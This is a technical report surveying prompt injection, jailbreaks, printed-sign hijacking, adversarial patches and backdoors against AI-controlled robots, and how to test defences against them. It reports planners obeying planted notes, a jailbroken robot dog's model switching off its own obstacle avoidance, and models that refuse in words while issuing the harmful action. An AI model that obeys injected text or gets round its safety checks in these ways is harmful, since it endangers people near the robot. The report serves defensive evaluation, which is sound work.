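# Testing defences against prompt injection and other attacks on AI-controlled robots

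## How AI models control robots and how attackers interfere

Many robots now use large AI models, of the kind that run chatbots, to decide what to do. A person gives an order in ordinary language, the model chooses the actions, and motors carry them out. This lets a robot handle orders and rooms that its engineers didn't program it for. It also gives outsiders a new way to interfere, because any words, pictures or sensor readings that reach the model may change what the robot does. The best-known attack of this kind is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Researchers have used prompt injection and related attacks to misdirect real robot arms, a small car, a commercial robot dog and simulated drones, and they have proposed dozens of defences. Judging a defence requires knowing where in the robot an attack enters, which depends on how the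 model is connected to the rest of the machine.

### Three designs

In the simplest design, a language model serves as a planner, turning a command into steps that other software carries out. Engineers supply a list of ready-made skills, and the model replies with a sequence of calls to them. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks on the Unitree Go2, a commercially available robot dog whose model could call 24 such functions, including walking, lying down and taking a picture. Early planners tended to propose steps that sounded sensible but the robot could not perform. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, addressed this by matching the language model's suggestions to what the robot could physically do. Inner Monologue, from the same year, reported the result of each action to the model so that it could revise its plan. *Trust in LLM-controlled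 Robotics* (Huang, Karthick and colleagues, 2026) treats that feedback as a standard part of the design, alongside the planner, the hardware and a translation layer that converts the planner's text into code.

A vision-language planner does the same job but also reads camera images. A current example is Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) released on 30 July. It plans tasks lasting several minutes and talks to people. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, by Hansen and Xu, explains that it can also call outside tools such as Google Search before handing the movement itself to another model. Each of these abilities brings in more text that the robot's operator did not write.

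That other model is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes camera images and a command and outputs robot motions directly. There may be no written plan for a person or a checking program to read before the arm moves. Large systems often combine the designs. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a Gemini planner tracked the workflow while a VLA model moved a humanoid robot's arms and hands, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the VLA model's launch.

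### One command and its weak points

In *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) gave three vision-language planners the command "Place a fruit in the blue basket." Each model also received one overhead photograph of a table with a red, a green and a blue basket and some plastic fruit and vegetables. It returned the item to pick, the basket to put it in, a short list of steps and a reason. The study did not carry out these steps, but in a complete robot, control software would turn them into a path for the arm, the gripper would move the fruit to the basket, and the next photograph would show the changed table.

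Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a survey of attacks and defences, write this loop as

(u, mₜ, oₜ) → sₜ → hₜ → pₜ → aₜ → rₜ₊₁ → xₜ₊₁

where u is the command, m the robot's memory and other background text, and o the camera image. From these the system forms s, a description of the scene (a banana here, a blue basket there), then some internal reasoning h, a plan p and an executable action a. The action changes the robot's own state r and the world x, and a new image starts the next round. A VLA model may go from the left-hand side to a without exposing anything in the middle.

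An outsider can interfere at nearly every stage of this process. Liu and colleagues distinguish twelve entry points and classify each attack by the first one it corrupts, regardless of the damage that follows.

The most obvious way to interfere with a robot is through its command channel. In a direct prompt injection, someone without authority over the robot speaks or types a command, for example to make it put a banana in a different place from the one its user chose. A jailbreak uses the same channel, but is worded to make a model do something its developers trained it to refuse, such as moving a knife towards a person. Harmless requests such as moving a banana don't require a jailbreak. The person attempting one may well be the robot's rightful user.

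In a physical prompt injection, the attacker leaves text in the robot's surroundings, such as a printed note beside the baskets that redirects the fruit to the green one. An adversarial patch may also be printed on paper, but it carries a pattern computed to make a model misread an image, so that the model sees the green basket as blue. Attackers can also mislead the robot with false sensor data. They can inject phantom objects into the readings of a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, or leave the sensors alone and forge the scene description that the planner receives. Liu and colleagues point out that a planner given a forged object position can follow the user's command correctly and still do the wrong thing.

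A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model during training, before anyone gives the robot an order. A trigger, such as a particular word or a particular object on the table, sets it off later. Attackers take care to preserve the model's normal performance, so a month of sorting fruit flawlessly is no evidence that a robot lacks a backdoor.

Attackers can also interfere through stored memories, the robot's internal network, messages from other robots and motor commands. Researchers have studied the possible entry points very unevenly. Of the 58 attack studies that Liu and colleagues had collected by mid-August 2026, 29 concern cameras and other sensors, 4 the scene description and 2 the robot's memory and background text. The less-studied entry points may be just as dangerous.

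### Text read correctly and images misread

The note and the patch reach the model in the same way, but they need different defences because they cause different errors. A successful patch makes the model wrong about what is on the table. With a successful note, the model identifies the objects and reads the words correctly, but wrongly follows the note instead of the person in charge. Liu and colleagues conclude that preventing the first error requires perception that is harder to fool. Preventing the second requires provenance, a record of which source each piece of information came from, and rules about what each source may change. Filtering for malicious wording is a poor substitute, because the note can be perfectly polite.

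Samarakoon and colleagues supply the best measurement of this. They photographed twenty different notes in three table layouts and put them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, the first a model from 2024 and the others from 2025. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack trials in which the attacker's goal is reached, came to 27.0%, 29.4% and 5.0%. In 99.9% of the successful attacks the model mentioned the note in its stated reason. The rate for each model therefore splits into two factors:

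ASR ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned the notes in 35.1% of trials and followed them in 76.7% of those, or about 27% of all trials. For Qwen3-VL-32B the figures were 24.2% and 20.7%, or about 5% of all trials. Qwen3-VL-32B mentioned the notes somewhat less often, but the larger difference is that it usually did not follow them. Results also depended on the type of note. Notes that only labelled a place as the usual destination never succeeded on any model, whereas notes that claimed to come from the system, the operator or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, depending on how the command was phrased. A harmless greeting in the same spot never produced an attacker's result. The team found the mentions by searching for keywords, which is crude, but the pattern is hard to explain if the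 models had simply misread the scene.

### The studies that established the threat

*BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on two real robot arms, a UR3e and a myCobot 280, with GPT-4-turbo as the planner. The attacker could only talk to the robot, as any user could, and made requests in seven categories of harm, from physical injury to sabotage, first plainly and then in disguise. One disguise asked the model to play a role, another reworded the request to hide its purpose, and another exploited planners that refuse in words while still issuing the action. The arms carried out 22.85% of the plain requests and, on average, 68.57% of the disguised ones, with 35 trials per attack. In tests without an arm, the disguises succeeded 65% to 83% of the time on GPT-4-turbo but only 45% to 54% on GPT-4o, so any such figure should be quoted with the model's name.

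Three months later Robey and colleagues automated the search. In their program, RoboPAIR, one language model writes a request and sends it to the robot's model. A second model scores how harmful the answer is, and a third scores whether the robot could execute it. The scores go back to the first model for another attempt, up to ten times. The check on execution matters. An older version for chatbots, which lacked this check, succeeded only 5 times out of 35 on one of the robots, partly because it misused the planner's available functions.

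The team tried RoboPAIR on three systems that gave the attacker different degrees of access. Dolphins, a driving model from NVIDIA, has public weights, and the attack on it produced only written driving plans for video clips. For the Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner, the attacker knew the planner's instructions but had no access to the control software beneath it. The attacker could reach the Go2 robot dog, which apparently ran GPT-3.5, only by voice. Plain harmful requests succeeded in 5 of 35 trials on Dolphins, 1 on the Jackal and 3 on the Go2, while RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 on each. The 35 trials were seven harmful tasks repeated five times, so they cover a narrow range of requests. On the Go2, the team counted a success only when the dog physically did what they had asked. The Go2's list of functions includes one that switches off obstacle avoidance, and a jailbroken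 model called it, which shows that a safety feature the planner can turn off gives no protection once an attacker controls the planner.

Both of those attacks came through the command channel. In *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed that a sign in the surroundings could have a similar effect. Their program searches for a sign's words and colours, using many pictures of a scene so that the sign works from views the attacker has not seen. They tested it on GPT-4o and on InternVL2.5 8B, a small open model. With GPT-4o, the signs made a drone's planner choose a crowded rooftop for an emergency landing in 72.8% of trials, changed a driving model's decision in 81.8%, and made a tracking drone accept the wrong car in 92.0%. UC Santa Cruz's own account, *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026), still gives an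 earlier landing figure of 68.1%.

Those rates come from single images. In a flight simulator, where the drone's view changed as it flew, a sign diverted it to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, it always chose the safe roof. The team also printed signs for a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its path. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 87.8% of cases with the sign on that vehicle and 92.5% with the sign beside it, compared with 4.3% with no sign. These percentages are based on photographs from the car's viewpoint, not on a count of collisions. In one explanation, GPT-4o noted that moving forward could cause a crash, but gave the sign as its reason to proceed.

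In CHAI, the text's appearance affected the attack's success even when the model read the words correctly. For the landing task on GPT-4o, well-chosen words in plain colours succeeded 25.5% of the time, and the same approach with optimised colours succeeded 72.8% of the time. Stopping plain black-on-white notes therefore shows only that a defence works against the weaker version of the attack. CHAI's results also show why tests of defences need a baseline without the attack. On driving scenes that the search had not used, InternVL2.5 gave the attacker's preferred answer in 51% of cases with a sign and 33% without one, so much of the apparent success was ordinary error.

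All the models in these studies are old. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, Dolphins and GPT-4-turbo from 2023, and GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 from 2024, whereas Google DeepMind's newest VLA model, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), came out in November 2026. Resistance to jailbreaks has clearly improved since the older models. Alongside its new model, the company published ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred harmful robot requests disguised as normal ones. Its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of the attacks, 凤凰网 reported, and Gemini Robotics ER 2, a robot planner released in July 2026, resisted 82%. The 2024 rates therefore don't show how often attacks would succeed on a current robot, but the planner's failures suggest that the problem persists in newer models.

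### Proposed, tested, and tested against an informed attacker

Burbano and colleagues list several possible defences against hostile signs, including filters for text in camera images, further training of the model, and methods with a mathematical guarantee. They tested none of these, so even the sensible ones might fail in practice. They also note that simple defences have limits. For example, a robot that accepts only authenticated instructions suits a household with known members, but on a public road it would have to ignore a worker holding up a sign.

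Zhang and colleagues also tested a check that compares what the model says with what it plans to do. On LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023, the check cut the success rate of the attack that exploits verbal refusals from 36% to 21%. The rate for reworded requests fell only from 60% to 58%, which makes sense because the model's words and actions agree in those cases. Samarakoon and colleagues tested three defences on the same twenty notes that they had used on undefended models. These notes are a fixed attack, written without taking the defence into account. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or searches for the attack with the defence in place, which anyone who had read about the defence or could probe the robot would be able to do. Samarakoon and colleagues leave that harder test to future work.

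The two kinds of test can give very different results. A model's training to refuse harmful requests is a defence, and the Jackal robot's planner refused 34 of 35 plain ones. A tester who stopped there would have reported that the robot was safe 97% of the time. But two stock disguises for such requests, written without any search, succeeded in 30 and 32 of 35 trials. RoboPAIR, which used the planner's answers to revise its prompts, succeeded in all 35. Gemini 4 Argon's 99.5% comes from a ready-made set of prompts, and it is not known how well the model would resist a search aimed at it.

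## Listing the proposed defences and what each was tested on

Several research groups have catalogued attacks on AI-controlled robots and the defences against them. One of the most detailed catalogues, by Liu and colleagues, lists 58 attack records and 61 defence records. Its tables show where researchers have concentrated their efforts, but they are less useful for choosing a defence, because most of the 61 defence records give no sign that the designers considered an attacker.

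### Building a catalogue

Every later count depends on what each survey covered. Huang and colleagues included only attacks on the reasoning of a language-model planner. They left out attacks on vision and motor control, so their survey does not cover adversarial patches or the defences against them. Liu and colleagues covered a wider range and sorted their defence records into tiers. Of these records, 36 directly concern a large AI model that helps to control a robot, 22 come from neighbouring areas such as self-driving cars, and 3 concern the networks and robot teams that such a robot might belong to.

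Finding the papers takes several rounds of searching because researchers haven't settled on names. Studies of hostile text in a robot's surroundings have appeared under "prompt injection", "environmental jailbreak" and "command hijacking", and a search for one phrase misses the others. For *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey), Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) added each new term they found to their search and followed citations in both directions. They began with 290 candidates. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers left 214, screening titles and abstracts left 150, and reading full texts left 118, of which 96 entered the final catalogue in June 2026.

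Liu and colleagues used that catalogue as one of their two main starting points, so agreement between their work and the catalogue is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Both will also go out of date quickly, since 50 of the 61 defences date from 2025 or 2026.

Each defence needs an entry that records where the attack enters, where the defence acts, what access the defence needs and how its designers tested it. The first two are easy to confuse. For example, a gate stops a bad plan before it reaches the motors, but the attack may have entered through a spoken command, a sign or a forged sensor reading.

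Whether a company can use a defence depends on its access to the model. Gong and colleagues distinguish black-box access (only sending inputs and seeing outputs), grey-box access (some internal signals) and white-box access (the model's weights or training). Of the seven security defences in their table that work on the model itself, six need white-box access and one needs grey-box access, so a company that rents a closed model over the internet can't install any of them.

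The record of testing for each defence should give the attack strength (no attack, fixed attacks or adaptive attacks) and the test setting (model output only, simulation or a moving robot). Together, these make up the defence's grade. Liu and colleagues have a column for something close to the test setting, but neither they nor Gong and colleagues have one for attack strength.

### Coding by the first compromised boundary

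Liu and colleagues classify attacks by the first entry point that the attacker corrupts, which they call the first compromised trust boundary. They write an attack as

A = ⟨B₀, M, P, E⟩

where B₀ is that first boundary, M the technique, P the path through the rest of the system and E the final effect. Take a printed note that sends a banana to the wrong basket. B₀ is the text in the surroundings, M is prompt injection, P runs through the plan and the action, and E is the misplaced banana.

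For cases that are hard to classify, the coder works through twelve yes-or-no questions and stops at the first yes. The first is whether someone planted the malicious influence before deployment, during the model's training or distribution. Backdoors are classified here, even if the trigger is an object that a camera later captures on the table. The next questions are whether the attack came through the user's command channel, and then whether it came from memory, retrieved documents or a tool's reply. After that, the coder checks whether it came from real content in the scene that the sensors read correctly, such as a printed note. The following question is about altered sensor signals, which include adversarial patches.

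The rule is useful because the same technique can reach a robot by several routes. A prompt injection may come from a person speaking to the robot, a stored memory, a sign on the wall or another robot. A catalogue sorted by technique would put all of these in one row, even though a defence that verifies the speaker's identity would not stop an injection written on a sign.

The published counts follow the rule only loosely. Liu and colleagues also code records for the places an attack passes through or aims at, and their table doesn't mark which code is the point of entry. The BadRobot attacks, for instance, enter through spoken commands but also have codes for internal reasoning, planning and action. The 58 attack records carry 149 codes between them and the 61 defence records carry 157, or about two and a half each. All 29 attack records coded for the action interface, where a model's output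 becomes commands the robot can execute, also have at least one other code. The counts therefore show which parts of a robot researchers have studied, but are a poor guide to how often attackers enter at each part.

### Where the defences are

| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Model, training data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User's commands | 15 | 8 |
| Memory and background text | 2 | 2 |
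| Text and signs in the surroundings | 10 | 5 |
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Scene description and the robot's own state | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Action interface | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware and networks | 6 | 2 |
| Messages from other robots | 4 | 4 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 |

Most defences act late, close to the robot's physical actions. Three quarters of the records cover the action interface, and 18 cover execution control, which includes trajectories, motor commands and emergency stops. Liu and colleagues attribute this to engineering preference, because researchers who can't fully trust the model put a last barrier in front of the motors. Such a barrier works regardless of how the attack got in. But it may not detect a poisoned memory or a forged scene description, and if it relies on that description, it will check the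 plan against false facts.

Middleware, the software that passes messages between a robot's parts, has only two defence records, compared with six attack records. One defence checks the commands that a planner sends to the control software. The other watches for tampering on the link between a military ground robot and its control station.

There are five defence records and ten attack records for text in the robot's surroundings. The defences are: J-DAPT, a jailbreak detector that reads both words and images; SafeMind, which checks an agent's work at several stages; a firewall that combines fixed rules with a judgement about meaning; a set of defences against printed notes; and a scheme that separates what the robot sees from what it decides.

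Whether this shortage matters depends on what the attacker wants. A gate that keeps the arm away from people would stop a dangerous movement whether the instruction came from a sign or a user. The catalogue doesn't count this protection, so its figure of five probably understates the protection against dangerous actions. The shortage is real, though, for attacks that misdirect the robot without breaking a safety rule. For example, the same gate would not stop a note from redirecting a banana to the green basket.

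Liu and colleagues warn against reading the counts as a measure of danger. Many studies focus on cameras, partly because image attacks are easy to score. Few researchers have studied false memories, though a false memory can affect a robot long after the attacker has left.

### Other ways to sort the same studies

Gong and colleagues sort studies into four nested layers: the model, the rest of the robot, the supporting services (such as cloud servers, networks and other robots) and governance. They assign each study to the layer where the risk or the defence originates. For example, a poisoned model belongs to the model layer and a tampered middleware package to the supporting services. Sorting studies this way makes it easier to see whether the model's developer, the robot's builder or the company that runs the servers could install a defence. The scheme also treats privacy and legal responsibility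 separately.

However, Gong and colleagues group CHAI's misleading signs with adversarial patches under "visual manipulation", which obscures a difference that matters for prompt injection. The two attacks need different defences because only the patch makes the model misread the scene.

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides both attacks and defences into those that act during training and those that act while the model is running. An attack and its defence can fall into different groups. A backdoor is planted during training, but TrustVLA, one of the 61 defence records, looks for the backdoor's trigger in the camera image while the robot is working and paints over it. This division shows which defences remain available to someone who has bought a finished model and can no longer change its training. It is coarse, though, because jailbreaks, patches and printed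 notes all reach a running robot and therefore fall into the same group.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these surveys. It covers more than 500 papers and sorts them by stage: perception, cognition, planning, action and interaction, and finally "agentic" systems with memory and tools. This order shows how an early error spreads, as when a misidentified object leads to a bad plan and then a dangerous movement. A printed note is hard to place in this scheme because it arrives through the camera but causes an error of planning. Not all of these papers tested robots. The survey includes general AI research that Li, Zheng and colleagues judged relevant to robots, and its table of attacks on vision, which goes back to 2017, consists mostly of attacks on image classifiers, object detectors and trackers.

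The first-boundary scheme is the best of the four for testing a defence because it separates attacks that need different remedies. Adding two columns from the other schemes, one for access and one for timing, makes it better.

### How many of the 61 defences answer an attacker

The defence table by Liu and colleagues has a "validation environment" column, which records where each system ran but not how hard the test was. Of the 61 records, 32 list simulation alone. AHA, a model that detects and explains failed robot movements, has the entry "Real robot / simulation", while TrustVLA has "Simulation". Only TrustVLA is designed to counter an attacker, so AHA's real-robot entry doesn't mean there is stronger evidence that it works against attacks.

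Liu and colleagues did not count how many of the defences they list are meant to counter an attacker. The count below is original to this report and classifies their 61 records based on the title, the defence's mechanism label, and whether the same paper also appears in their list of attacks.

| What the title, label or paper points to | Defence records | Of these, at the action interface |
|---|---|---|
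| An attacker | 17 | 6 |
| Ordinary failures | 9 | 8 |
| Neither clearly | 35 | 32 |
| Total | 61 | 46 |

Of the seventeen records, four deal with altered images or false sensor signals, four with compromised or hostile robots in a team, three with backdoors, and three with instructions planted in the surroundings. The other three deal with one attack each: prompt injection against mobile robots, jailbreaks, and network tampering. Three of the seventeen list no AI model because they protect robot teams and communication links of any kind. In the other fourteen, a defence protects an AI-controlled robot from an attacker.

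The nine records on ordinary failures include AHA, REFLECT and Safe-VLN. REFLECT summarises a robot's experience to explain and correct its mistakes, and Safe-VLN keeps a robot from bumping into things as it follows directions. These tools are useful, and some might help during an attack, but their published results are no evidence of that. For example, a detector built to notice dropped objects may not raise an alarm when a note leads the robot to put a banana in the wrong basket without dropping it.

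The catalogue probably includes failure detectors because its sources do. Gong and colleagues define risk in a way that doesn't require an adversary, and they list five of the nine detectors as "runtime guardrails". Their definition is reasonable for a survey of everything that can go wrong with a robot, but readers looking for protection against attackers may mistake every entry for a candidate defence.

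The action interface has the most records, 46, but only 6 of them concern an attacker, compared with 11 of the 15 records that don't cover it. Of the 18 records on execution control, 8 concern ordinary failures and 2 concern an attacker. Much of the work that makes defences near the motors look plentiful is research on making robots more reliable.

Seventeen is a minimum, because some designers of the methods in the 35 undecided records surely ran attacks without mentioning them in the title. These records include methods that check plans against logical rules, train a model to respect safety limits, or make it better at its tasks. RoboGuard, for example, turns safety rules into formal logic and checks a planner's output against them. Nothing in its title or label refers to an attacker, but its authors are the same five people who built RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreaking program, so they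 very likely tried jailbreaks on it. Settling such cases requires reading each paper's evaluation section and recording what attack, if any, the designers ran.

Inclusion among the seventeen also does not prove that a defence has passed a hard test. Ten of the seventeen come from papers that also appear in the list of attacks, so the same team devised both the attack and the defence. Such a team has the advantage of a working attack to test against, but it may test the defence only on that attack.

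### Checking doubtful entries

Liu and colleagues use the words "real robot" in the validation column for only four of the seventeen entries, and one of these is wrong. That entry, which says only "Real robot", covers three defences against printed notes: an instruction to the model to disregard text in the scene, a second call to the model for verification, and software that masks text in the image.

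The record comes from the printed-note study by Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), which has circulated under two titles. Liu and colleagues cite it as *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* in their list of attacks. Their reference for the defences has the same preprint number, and the three defences match, so both references are to the same study.

Samarakoon and colleagues showed the models photographs of a real Kinova robot arm's workspace, but left out the arm's movements so that they could study the models' reasoning on identical inputs. The test setting is therefore "model output only", and the attack strength is "fixed attacks".

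A catalogue should also list distinct cases separately from trials. The team ran 5,400 trials of text masking, but these covered 540 distinct cases, made by combining 60 photographs (20 notes in 3 table layouts) with 3 commands and 3 models. The team repeated each case ten times, with the models set to vary their answers as little as possible. The repeats show whether a model is consistent, but not how the defence would handle a new note.

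The entry should also be split into three. The instruction changes the prompt, the masking changes the image before the model receives it, and the verification adds another call to the model. Someone with a closed model could use all three, but they fail in different ways, so each needs its own row of results.

There are also errors in the other direction. The table by Liu and colleagues lists "Simulation" for SAFE, which detects failures from a VLA model's internal signals, whereas Gong and colleagues name it among the studies with real-world tests. The two catalogues also disagree about one of the two middleware defences. Liu and colleagues describe it as a check on the structure of a planner's commands, while Gong and colleagues describe it as a second language model that compares the commands' meaning with the user's original instruction. The difference matters because a backdoor can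 replace a safe command with a dangerous but well-formed one, which a check on structure would let through.

For three other defences, the catalogues give different titles under the same preprint number. Liu and colleagues' table lists the first as "Runtime Verification" for VLA models, while Gong and colleagues' references list it as a "Robot reward model" used to verify a model's actions as it runs. The second is listed as "Robust" models made by merging in the table and as "cross-skill model merging" in the references. The third is a method for "Robustness/Recovery" in the table, but in the references it is a method for detecting reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Preprints do change their titles, so these may not all be mistakes. But all three titles in Liu and colleagues' table sound more like defences than those in the references, and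 all three papers are among the 35 undecided records, so they are good ones to open first.

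## Designing a test that can show a defence works

Suppose a company wants to know whether masking text in the camera image protects a fruit-sorting robot from printed notes. Its engineers have to decide what the attacker knows and can touch, which attacks to run, where to run them, what counts as a success, how to measure the defence's drawbacks and how many times to repeat the trials. A mistake in any of these decisions can give a useless defence a perfect score. The engineers should make the decisions in this order because each one limits the later ones.

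### The attacker's knowledge and reach

The engineers begin by writing down what the attacker can touch and what the attacker knows. Here, the attacker can leave a note on the table but can't speak to the robot or change its software. They could know nothing about the defence, know only that it masks text, or know every detail of the masking program. The engineers also need to set limits on the attacker's resources, because a filter may stop a stranger who leaves one note and never sees the result but fail against someone who buys the same robot and practises at home. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting how many queries an attack takes, what access it needs and how much effort it takes to set up.

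This description also shows which published tests are relevant. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, or shared set of test cases, for jailbreaks of robot planners. Its definition of an attack covers changes to the command, the image or both, but all four of its attacks rewrite the command. A defence could therefore do well on RoboJailBench and be useless against printed notes, even though every test case includes a picture.

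### Choosing fixed and adaptive attacks

Fixed attacks are the place to start because they are easy to run and allow comparisons between defences, but they are informative only if they work on the undefended robot. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran nine attacks on three VLA models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, RoboGCG, adds computed text to the command. In simulation, it froze the arm in 79% of trials on OpenVLA, 7% on SpatialVLA and none on π0-fast. Anyone who tested a defence on π0-fast with this attack would record perfect protection, even if the defence did nothing.

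For the adaptive attack, the engineers switch the masking on and search for notes that still work, such as lettering that the text detector misses but the planner can read. Researchers have broken many defences for text-only models in this way. The search has to include the defence. *VLA-Risk*, a benchmark submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, attacks each scene with the wording that did the most damage to an undefended model, which makes it a fixed attack for any defence added later.

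The same applies to attacks that testers compute on one model and reuse on another. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) includes POEX, an attack computed on a small stand-in model and transferred to the robot's planner. The software for RoboJailBench generates requests with RoboPAIR, the automated jailbreaking program, and stores them for later tests. Those stored requests are also fixed attacks unless a tester repeats RoboPAIR's search for each defence.

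A failed adaptive attack is little evidence that a defence works if the search for attacks was weak. Engineers should run the same search, with the same budget, against the undefended robot and show that it succeeds there.

### The test setting and the two-part grade

A test can stop at the model's output, continue in a simulator or use a moving robot. Liu and colleagues propose starting with large, repeatable tests in simulators, then checking whether the attack and defence still work through real sensors, and finally running both on a real robot. For dangerous tests they advise safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets, and an emergency stop that works independently of everything else.

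A defence's grade pairs the attack strength with the test setting, in that order. The masking defence tested by Samarakoon and colleagues, for example, has the grade (fixed attacks, model output only). Both halves must come from the same test. If a team searches for adaptive attacks on still photographs and then tries a few ready-made notes on a moving arm, the defence gets two grades, (adaptive attacks, model output only) and (fixed attacks, moving robot), but not (adaptive attacks, moving robot). The grade describes only how hard the test was, so a defence can have the highest grade and still perform terribly.

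The grade should record the setting separately because results don't change predictably between settings. On π0-fast, the TabVLA backdoor, which is triggered by something in the camera image, succeeded in 94% of simulated trials but only 20% of trials on a real Franka arm. Li and colleagues' own backdoor, BackdoorVLA, succeeded in 48% of simulated trials and 50% on the arm. The tasks and triggers also differed, so these comparisons are rough, but they rule out applying a standard correction to simulated results.

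### What counts as a successful attack

An attack on a planner can succeed on paper and fail in the room. Liu and colleagues therefore define two success rates. Let G be the attacker's goal, such as a banana in the green basket. In trial i, pᵢ is the robot's plan and xᵢ is the final state of the physical world. Over N trials,

P-ASR = (1/N) Σ 1[pᵢ meets G]

E-ASR = (1/N) Σ 1[xᵢ meets G]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. P-ASR is the rate at the plan stage and E-ASR is the rate after execution. A VLA model that produces no written plan has only an E-ASR.

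When P-ASR is higher than E-ASR, some bad plans were not carried out. A gate may have stopped them, or the robot may have failed at the task, for example by dropping an object. Only the gate counts as protection, because a more skilful robot would carry out the plans that a clumsy one fails to complete. To tell the two causes apart, engineers need to run each task four ways, with and without the attack and with and without the defence. If the gate is responsible, turning it off should narrow the gap between the two rates.

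*SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) found such a gap, although it tested plain hazardous requests instead of attacks. It gave 300 detailed hazardous tasks to nine household-robot planners running on GPT-4, a model from 2023. GPT-4 also judged whether each plan would achieve the hazardous goal, and the simulator recorded whether it did. For a planner called ProgPrompt, GPT-4 judged that 68% of the plans would succeed, and 51% succeeded in the simulator. The 17-point gap is not evidence of safety, because the planner had no gate and the robot could execute only 30% of the steps it proposed.

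The simulator can also record a higher success rate than the judge. For another planner, Lota-Bench, GPT-4 judged 38% of the plans successful, but the simulator recorded success in 60%. The judge may have missed harmful plans, or the simulator's conditions may have been too easy to meet. Simulators also miss some outcomes. The one in SafeAgentBench has no "wet" state, so it can't register that a robot has poured water over something. Yin and colleagues checked the GPT-4 judge against 1,008 human ratings and found 90% to 92% agreement. That agreement is high enough to compare success rates of 68% and 38%, but not to support a claim that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time.

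To measure the benefit of a defence, Liu and colleagues subtract the success rate with the defence from the rate without it:

ΔASR = ASR₀ − ASR_d

A test report should always give the attack success rates with and without the defence alongside the difference between them (ΔASR). Masking reduced the success of printed notes to zero on both GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B, but ΔASR was 27 points for GPT-4o and only 5 for Qwen3-VL-32B, because Qwen3-VL-32B seldom followed the notes even without masking.

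When an attack aims only to make the robot fail, ordinary mistakes can be counted as successful attacks. AttackVLA scores these attacks as one minus the task success rate, which gave a printed patch on the real arm a score of 42.5%. But a backdoored version of the same model, on the same arm, completed only 60% of its tasks when no trigger was present. The formula would give that a 40% attack success rate, even though nobody had triggered the backdoor. The two models are not identical, so this doesn't prove that the patch was harmless, but the 42.5% means little without the same model's failure rate on the same task without the patch. Li and colleagues themselves warn that such failures are hard to attribute.

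VLA-Risk defines attack success rate (ASR) in two opposite ways. For misleading text in the image, ASR is the share of normal task success that the attack destroys. For impossible commands, such as a request to pour a bottle upwards, the robot should decline, so ASR is the success rate under attack divided by the normal rate. Mislabelled objects cut OpenVLA's success rate from 72.5% to 31%, an ASR of 57%, while contradictory directions cut it from 82% to 71%, an ASR of 87%. VLA-Risk concludes that attacks through commands do more damage than attacks through images, with average ASRs of 64% and 39%, but these averages measure different things. A robot that safely stopped whenever it saw a misleading label would also get the worst possible score on the image attacks.

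### Measuring what the defence costs

A defence that makes a robot refuse every command leaves it useless but reduces its attack success rate (ASR) to zero. If attacks succeeded 27% of the time without the defence, ΔASR is 27 points, the best possible result.

A defence can achieve the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in a test and still stop the robot from doing its job. Li and colleagues tested several defences against BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA in simulation. Without a defence, the backdoor succeeded in 75% of trials. Adding random changes to the image or the command made no difference, and screening commands with a language model reduced the rate to 55%. "Safe Prompting", which adds a protective sentence to the user's command, reduced it to 0%, but also reduced clean task success to 0%.

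The remedy is to measure clean task success with and without the defence, and to count false stops separately. RoboJailBench does this with pairs of commands for the same picture. One asks the robot to place a water bottle in a drawer, for example, and the other asks it to smash the bottle against the counter. The share of harmless commands that the model accepts is its utility rate (UR). The security rate (SR) is one minus the average ASR over the four attacks. Yeke and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean:

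SU-HM = 2 × SR × UR / (SR + UR)

A robot that always refuses has an SR of 100% and a UR of 0%, so its combined score is zero. The combined score fixes the main problem, but averaging over attacks creates another. On one set of 100 images, adding safety instructions to Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, Google's robot planner at the time, produced an SR of 51.5%, a UR of 98% and the best combined score of the options tested. Yet requests reworded to hide their purpose still succeeded on all 100 images. An attacker would use the attack that works, so a report should give the highest ASR for any single attack as well as the average.

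The utility rate also needs checking. Without a defence, the planner refused between 2% and 11% of harmless commands, but with RoboGuard, the gate based on formal logic, it accepted all of them in all six image sets. A gate that only rejects plans can't make a planner accept more commands, so the rise suggests that the harmless commands were not subject to the planner's own refusals in the same way as the attacks were.

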